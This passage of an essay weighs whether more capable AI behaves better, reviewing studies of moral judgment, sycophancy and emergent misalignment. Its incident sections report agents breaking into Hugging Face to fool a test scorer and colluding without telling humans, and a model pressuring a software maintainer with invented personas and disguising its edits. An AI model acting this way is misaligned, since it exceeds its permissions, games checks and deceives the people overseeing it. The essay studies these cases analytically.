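A related experiment suggests that people do notice such differences. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, reports that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game like the one above. The more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, both players did better if they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. When the two options differed only a little in value, the more intelligent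 players tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination suffered. If people treat slightly less able partners this way, it would be unwise to count on a superintelligence being more considerate.

### Why the human pattern might not extend to machines

Even if intelligent people were clearly kinder, intelligent machines might not be. Nearly everyone in these studies started life with similar social instincts, such as the willingness to help strangers that Railton described in small children, and then grew up among people who rewarded kindness and punished cruelty. The studies measure the effect of a bit more intelligence in people with those instincts and that upbringing, so they are very weak evidence about its effect in machines without them.

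The studies also cover only the human range of intelligence, and even the most intelligent person has to care how others treat her. If Fox is right, a far more capable machine would not have to care how people treat it.

Language models are in some ways more like the dogs than the crocodiles, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They also come in many sizes, which makes them easier to compare than people.

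### Larger models and average human choices

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology tested whether bigger models make more human-like moral choices. He compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), counting different versions and reasoning modes of a model separately. He used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

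The dilemmas varied nine factors, including whether the people in danger were young or old, how many of them there were, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto measured how strongly it affected a model's choices, which gave nine numbers per model. He then calculated the distance D between those nine numbers and the corresponding averages for people. The distance shrank with the number of parameters S roughly as

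D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Model size accounted for about half of the variation on this scale (R² = 0.50). A model with ten times as many parameters was only about 21% closer to the human averages, and at that rate it would take about a thousand times as many parameters to halve the distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer still, by about 31% (beta = −0.16 on Takemoto's logarithmic scale), though this advantage shrank as models got larger.

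Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment", but agreeing with the average person is different from being right. The nine factors included social status and physical fitness. If people on average would rather save an executive than a homeless man, a model gets closer to the human average by preferring the executive too. At best, the test measures knowledge of how people judge such cases, which is one part of moral competence. It reveals almost nothing about moral motivation, because an imaginary crash offers no incentive to choose badly.

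### Judgments that change under pressure

A model's moral answers are less useful if it abandons them as soon as someone objects. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then added a nudge, which claimed without giving reasons that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Some nudges supported the answer that the test counted as correct, and others supported the alternative. The table shows average results for strongly worded nudges.

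| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer after a misleading nudge | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after a helpful nudge | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Correlation between capability and giving way to misleading nudges | −0.78 | +0.03 |

"Capability" here means accuracy on the factual questions. More capable models were better at resisting misleading nudges on factual questions, but capability had almost no correlation with resisting them on moral questions. The models also followed helpful nudges more often than misleading ones on factual questions, as if they could partly tell the two apart, but followed both about equally often on moral questions.

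The equal rates for helpful and misleading nudges may reflect the moral questions more than the models, so they don't clearly show that capability makes models steadier about facts but leaves their morals as weak as before. Before any nudge, the models' moral answers matched the test's labels only 50.3% of the time on average, about what chance would give. GPT-4o, the most capable of the nine, scored 48.6%. Both kinds of nudge pushed a model away from its first answer. If the labels were effectively random relative to the model's answers, both kinds would therefore have the same effect, however good or bad the model's moral judgment was.

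The correlation of +0.03 is also fragile. The smallest model, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, gave way to misleading nudges on 67.9% of factual questions but only 11.5% of moral ones. The paper's model-by-model figures give a correlation of about −0.13 for moral questions, or about −0.45 without this model. Nine models are too few to establish whether capability helps.

The evidence about reasoning is clearer. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to reason briefly before answering, the models gave way to misleading moral nudges 50.7% of the time, up from 37.1% without the reasoning. In a sample of these failures, the nudge usually appeared in the model's reasoning. This doesn't contradict Takemoto, who compared the choices models made without such pressure and included models built to reason at length. But it shows that reasoning can help a model find arguments for whatever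 someone has just told it.

Models that take in both images and text have similar trouble. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, showed 23 such models pictures with descriptions of moral situations, recorded their judgments, and then tried five ways of changing those judgments. These included inventing a legal or cultural excuse, forcing the model's answer to begin with the wrong verdict, and disagreeing with the model up to five times. On average, the judgments flipped 40.3% of the time. Larger or newer models were not reliably steadier.

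The trend with size differed between model families. When a user kept disagreeing, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters changed its judgment about 72% of the time and the one with 32 billion about 88%. In the InternVL3 family, the rate fell from about 51% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model changed its judgment about 90% of the time, though it was not much smaller than the largest InternVL3 model, so size alone can't explain the difference. How the developers trained each family probably matters more, particularly how much they rewarded the models for pleasing users.

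It isn't obvious whether a model that gives in to a user lacks competence or motivation. If an invented excuse fools it, it may not understand the situation well enough. If it drops a correct judgment because the user keeps saying "you are wrong", the problem looks more like motivation, as with an employee who signs accounts they know are false to keep the boss happy. Either way, a more capable model that is also keener to please could be more dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, however much it knows about ethics.

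### Good reasons and the choices that follow

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for a gap between what models say about morality and what they choose. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs. Other AI models classified more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage worry about punishment, those at stage 4 respect law and order, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to general principles such as human rights.

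86% of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, while about half of human adults reason at stage 4 and only about a fifth above it. Larger models scored slightly higher, but even the model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, averaged 5.17. If these scores measured moral development, that model would be ahead of most adults. Kasat and colleagues suggest instead that the models have learned to talk like morally mature people, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

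Part of their evidence is that the models' reasons didn't always match their choices. The two agreed fairly well overall (Cramér's V = 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 and then chose an action that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. For instance, an answer might put the right to life above property and then conclude that Heinz should obey the law. The gaps were largest in mid-sized models and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

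That last result gives mild support to the expectation that more capable models will be more consistent. The mismatch is hard to judge, though, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and someone can give a stage 6 argument for either choice in the Heinz case. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what AI companies train models to say, so a high score may partly measure vocabulary. The models also only stated what Heinz should do and did not have to act on it.

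These four studies are therefore much better evidence about competence than about motivation. More capable models seem to know more about how people judge moral questions. To find out whether they are also more motivated to do what they judge right, researchers would have to test them in situations where doing right means giving something up, such as a higher score on their task.

### Absorbed from text or trained in

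If more capable models do behave better, one explanation is that they absorb values along with everything else they learn from human writing. Another is that developers train the values in afterwards and put more effort into this for their best models.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb ordinary moral views from their training texts. A model learns to predict how a text continues, and the people who wrote those texts mostly shared such views. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with "wrong" and almost never with "a type of motor sport". Likewise, a model asked to design a very efficient paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. The essay concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models.

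This is a good explanation of moral competence. A model could hardly learn to write sensibly about families, hospitals and law courts without learning what people think is fair. The essay also points out that human feedback alone would be far too slow to teach a model so much. Takemoto's results fit this explanation, since developers are unlikely to have trained their chatbots on whether a car should spare passengers or pedestrians.

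But human writing also includes blackmail letters, propaganda and the diaries of real and fictional murderers, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. If a story introduces a poisoner, a plausible continuation has him poison someone. Text can therefore teach a model how both decent and vicious people behave without determining which of them it will behave like. The essay itself says that human feedback is crucial to making models conform to what users value, and that developers still need guardrails against harmful requests.

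Absorption is also evidence against the independence version of the orthogonality thesis but not the possibility version. In emergent misalignment, for example, narrow training on a flawed task seems to make a capable model broadly harmful. Absorption may also matter less as developers rely more on rewarding models for success at tasks such as programming, because a model can get better at those without reading more about right and wrong.

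The existing studies can't tell the two explanations apart, because they mostly tested models after their developers had finished with them. Takemoto, for instance, preferred models trained to follow instructions, since models fresh from learning to predict text often answer questions unreliably. A better experiment would test small and large models both before and after safety training. Some invented scores for good behaviour, out of 100, show how it would work:

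| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 60 |
| Large model | 50 | 85 |

Testing only the finished models would show that the large one scored 25 points higher, but not that it already led by 10 points before safety training. Absorption could explain those 10 points. The other 15 arose because training improved the large model by 35 points and the small one by only 20. The gap before training would have been 25 points if absorption explained all of it, and zero if safety training did.

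Before the first test, the experimenters would have to teach both models to follow instructions, using examples with as little moral content as possible. Otherwise they might mistake an inability to answer questions for bad character. They would also have to give both models the same safety training, or the 15 points might show only that the company had spent more money on the large one. Even with the same training, a large model might improve faster because it had already learned more about what its trainers meant by "harmful", in which case both explanations would apply.

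The scores should measure competence and motivation separately. Researchers could measure competence by asking models to predict how people would judge a plan. They could measure motivation by giving each model a task in which a harmful shortcut would raise its score and nobody seemed to be checking. Competence may well come mostly from the text used in initial training, and motivation mostly from later training. In that case, a large model without safety training would be excellent at predicting which shortcuts people would object to, but would still take them.

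Finally, the experimenters could train copies of both models just as hard towards cruel or dishonest behaviour. If the large model resisted this training more than the small one did, that would be the best evidence so far for Aaronson's smaller angle. If it learned the behaviour faster, greater capability would only have made it better at learning whatever it was trained to do.

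## What failures of recent AI systems say about competence and malice

Moral test scores are weak evidence of what a model does when it has days to work and something to gain from behaving badly. Real incidents were available to examine by the summer of 2026, but they are hard to interpret because very different causes can produce the same damage.

Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce the number of open complaints, and then finds that some customers' records are gone. The system may have worked out that a customer without a record can't have an open complaint. In that case it pursued the wrong goal competently, which is the failure Hawking had in mind. Or it may have botched the job, and would do something different if the company ran it again. Or it may have acted as if it wanted to harm the customers, and deleted the records of people who had never complained.

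These descriptions lead to different predictions. As a system with a wrong goal improves, it should find more records to delete, but it should stop deleting them if the company stops counting complaints. A system that botches jobs should make fewer mistakes per step as it improves, although longer jobs give it more chances to make one. If it makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step job only about 37% of the time. A system that behaves spitefully would do more damage as it became more capable, even when the damage didn't help with any task. Whether such systems would also become more common depends on how developers train them.

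### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that work through a task by taking many actions in a row. OpenAI had given them the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent proves it succeeded by submitting a secret piece of data called a flag. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

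OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack.

Many of these agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents that ran into this began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping that private data there would show how the scorer worked.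 They got into private databases and repositories but found little that helped. The attack faded when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face shut out the rest.

The agents were trying to beat a check that OpenAI had left out of its version of the test, so they could have handed in their flags and received full marks. They would still have been cheating, but with much less reason to touch Hugging Face. Like the factory planner's harmless plan D, this easier route might have protected Hugging Face without making the agents care more about it.

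The investigators used AI systems to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
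| Doing what another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to break in mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. This revised the first public account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported, following OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. 89 of the 100 agents were interested in solutions or earlier attempts, so the account had some basis, but stealing solutions was probably the less important motive.

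The list does not include a wish to harm Hugging Face. Unlike the malicious driver, who needed someone to soak, these agents would apparently have ignored Hugging Face if they hadn't thought it held something they could use. One agent that had organised much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no link between Hugging Face and their tasks. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

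### Agents that objected and carried on

The agents were not quite indifferent either. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept investigating with stolen login details but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* that this same agent had found the way into Hugging Face.

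METR found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what these agents did. An agent that gave harm no weight would have had no reason to hold back, so these agents behaved more like the planner that gave harm a weight of 0.4 and still chose the harmful plan. One of them reasoned as many people have at work. It noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

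The remark about peers is also interesting because the agents did more than maximise their own scores. METR noticed none taking other agents' discoveries and offering nothing in return, as a purely self-interested agent would have done. Some even ruined their own chance of passing to learn something about the scorer for the others. Railton hoped that machines that learned to cooperate would treat people as partners. These agents cooperated with one another, but METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain situations, which might explain some of the loyalty.

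Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for doing so. That is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. But the agents all had much the same goal, so the incident can't show whether agents with very different goals would have used the same methods.

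### How firmly the records establish motives

The numbers in the table are less certain than they look. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. They did not have time to check in detail how it classified the agents' motives. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR therefore warns that its account of the agents may be too charitable, which matters most for its finding that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

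Even a perfect reader would have had only the agents' written reasoning and actions as evidence. People often leave out the reason that mattered when they explain what they do, and a model's written reasoning may be incomplete too. METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were mostly hoping to find something interesting.

The best way to identify a motive is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers could give the same agents tasks they can solve, or tell them that nobody will check how they got the flag, and see whether any still attack an outside company. The investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents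 would have done something worse under other conditions.

Readers on LessWrong criticised these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access next time. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. The main conclusion about motive is believable partly because the agents' actions support it as well as their words. For more than a day before the attack, most of their activity on the message board went into ways of tricking the scorer.

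### Pressure on a software maintainer

Two weeks later something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

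In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into publicly used software. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. When someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people, and the deception was a by-product of looking for any route that might work. As at OpenAI, some agents had reason to think their task was impossible, because a mistake in the instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed. But AISI adds that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched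 off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone.

It is unclear whether the agent was indifferent to the maintainer or mistaken about him. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, it was mistaken rather than indifferent. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed.

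This conduct was also irregular. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with misbehavior must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that two very capable models can differ a good deal in how readily they misbehave. Mythos 5 usually didn't misbehave, but once it started, it could persist for a long time.

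### Errors that follow no goal

If a model misbehaves in some runs and not in others, perhaps it is wrong to speak of its goals at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. They gave models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

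error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 10², or 100. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias, but its variance is 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

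The experiments used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

Their clearest finding is that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This isn't only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, variance made up more of the error in the longer half, though both halves were about equally accurate. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected, which makes it hard to conclude that the model has a settled wish to survive.

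The results for model size were less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. They tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small and large models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

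Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, these systems would be more like a tired operator who opens the wrong valve than like Hawking's engineer.

### What "incoherent" means here

Incoherence is measured as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when answers become less scattered. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large one has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 10. The share due to variance rises from 20% to about 67%, so the large model counts as more incoherent, although its variance is half the small model's. A person who heard that the large model was "more incoherent" would probably expect its answers to be more scattered.

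Several critics made objections of this kind. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between the technical and ordinary meanings of its key term, the same objection Müller and Cannon made about the use of "intelligence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested, so they can't settle the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

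The AISI incident suggests a further problem with measuring incoherence by how much a model's behaviour varies between runs. A model that picked a new wrong goal on every run and pursued it brilliantly would score as almost wholly incoherent, although any one run could be a disaster of exactly the kind Hawking described. Mythos 5 was inconsistent between runs but persistent within its worst one, which was the only run that mattered to the maintainer.

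Hägele and colleagues caution that part of a model's bias comes from failing to do what training rewarded, and part from training that rewarded something other than what people wanted. They believe their tasks had very little of the second problem. Where it does exist, they worry that it will come to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one, which is Hawking's argument in statistical terms. The Hugging Face agents may be an example, since they went to extraordinary lengths to pass a test in a way that nobody wanted, though METR did not investigate how training had produced this.

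The agents in that incident also made many mistakes. They announced theories that others soon disproved, wrecked their own runs in failed experiments, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. But they also corrected one another and passed on their notes before their time ran out. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. They thought this impractical for agents in the real world, because such agents usually can't undo their actions. A large group of agents that check each other's work might get some of the same benefit, in which case the group could pursue a goal more steadily than any of its members.

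### Models that talk like villains

Unlike the AIs in those two incidents, some models have said they want to hurt people, after training with no obvious connection to hurting anyone. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model ordinary questions about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

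In the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so programming practice wasn't the cause. Insecure code wasn't enough either. A model trained on the same insecure code stayed well behaved if the user in its training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The harmful behaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Secretly giving a trusting beginner dangerous code implies malice, while supplying it to a teacher on request does not.

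Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found evidence for an explanation along these lines. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strong when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. On this account, the model had learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, which researchers call "personas", and the insecure code pushed it towards one of the worse ones.

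Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether such models describe themselves accurately. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code or on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then retrained them on the correct versions. All scores are averages over the three sizes and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful.

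| | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions chosen | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmful answers and never chose a harmful intention. The first column scores the worst of ten answers to each provocative question, so it shows a model's worst behavior rather than its typical behavior.

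The models' descriptions of themselves followed their behaviour fairly well, but not perfectly. After retraining on correct trivia, they hardly ever chose harmful intentions when describing themselves, but their worst answers were still far more harmful than at the start. This gap arose mainly in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on asking about their intentions would have wrongly concluded that the retraining had fixed them.

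The largest model became the most harmful of the three after the wrong trivia (0.80) and recovered best after the correct trivia (0.18). This fits the suspicion that a more capable model is better at learning whatever character its training teaches it. After the insecure code, however, the middle-sized model was the most harmful.

### Whether voiced hostility is malice

Malice, as defined at the start, is wanting harm to others for its own sake. A model that calls itself evil has produced malicious words, but so does an actor playing Iago, so the words alone don't show that the model is malicious.

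The questions about intentions don't establish malice either. One asked what the model would prefer when its actions might cause harm as a side effect, and the harmful option was "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". Someone who chooses this may be merely indifferent, like Hawking's engineer.

A better test would let a model do harm only by doing worse at its task. In the factory example, an indifferent planner always chooses a plan that produces 100 units and harms nobody over one that produces 95 and does 10 units of harm. A malicious planner with a weight of −1 scores the harmful plan at 105 and chooses it. If a model kept making that sort of choice in real tasks, without being asked to play a part, it would have malice in the narrow sense in which a heat-seeking missile has a goal. A questionnaire can't provide this evidence because the model gives up nothing by answering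 it.

The hostility is also inconsistent. Betley's model gave acceptable answers most of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, confirm that the effect is broad but varies from question to question. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from the activity the question produced inside the model *before* the harmful training. This suggests the training brings out tendencies the model already had in some areas more than in others. The hostility of a person who wanted to hurt others for its own sake would presumably depend less on the topic.

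The persona could still do harm, because a model with access to email and bank accounts might keep playing the villain while it used them. Its victims would be harmed even if it didn't really hate them. The harm would also differ from the harm at Hugging Face, because a system playing a villain might look for people to hurt even when hurting them served no other goal. The Future of Life Institute called the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring", which now looks too confident.

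### Character as well as goals

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar point in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He didn't think AI would inevitably seek power, because he rejected the assumption that it must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal and seek power as a means to it. He thought models pick up many human-like motives and personas from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal.

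He didn't find this entirely reassuring, because characters can go wrong in many ways. A model trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines might start to behave like one. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for what they have done to animals. Or it might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. A model that killed people because it thought they deserved it would not be indifferent like the engineer, nor quite malicious like the driver, because it would believe it was doing right.

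Amodei also described an experiment that connects cheating with hostility. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on tasks where it was possible to cheat, and told it not to. When it cheated anyway, it seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and it began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic stopped the destructive behavior by telling the model that cheating was welcome in those tasks. The model went on cheating but no longer treated this as a sign of bad character. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but Betley's experiment with the computer security class had a similar result, in that the same act had a different effect when someone had asked for it.

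If this is right, competence and malice are less separate than Hawking's contrast makes them sound. A model rewarded for finding clever ways to pass a test may also learn what sort of character passes tests that way, and act like that character in unrelated work.
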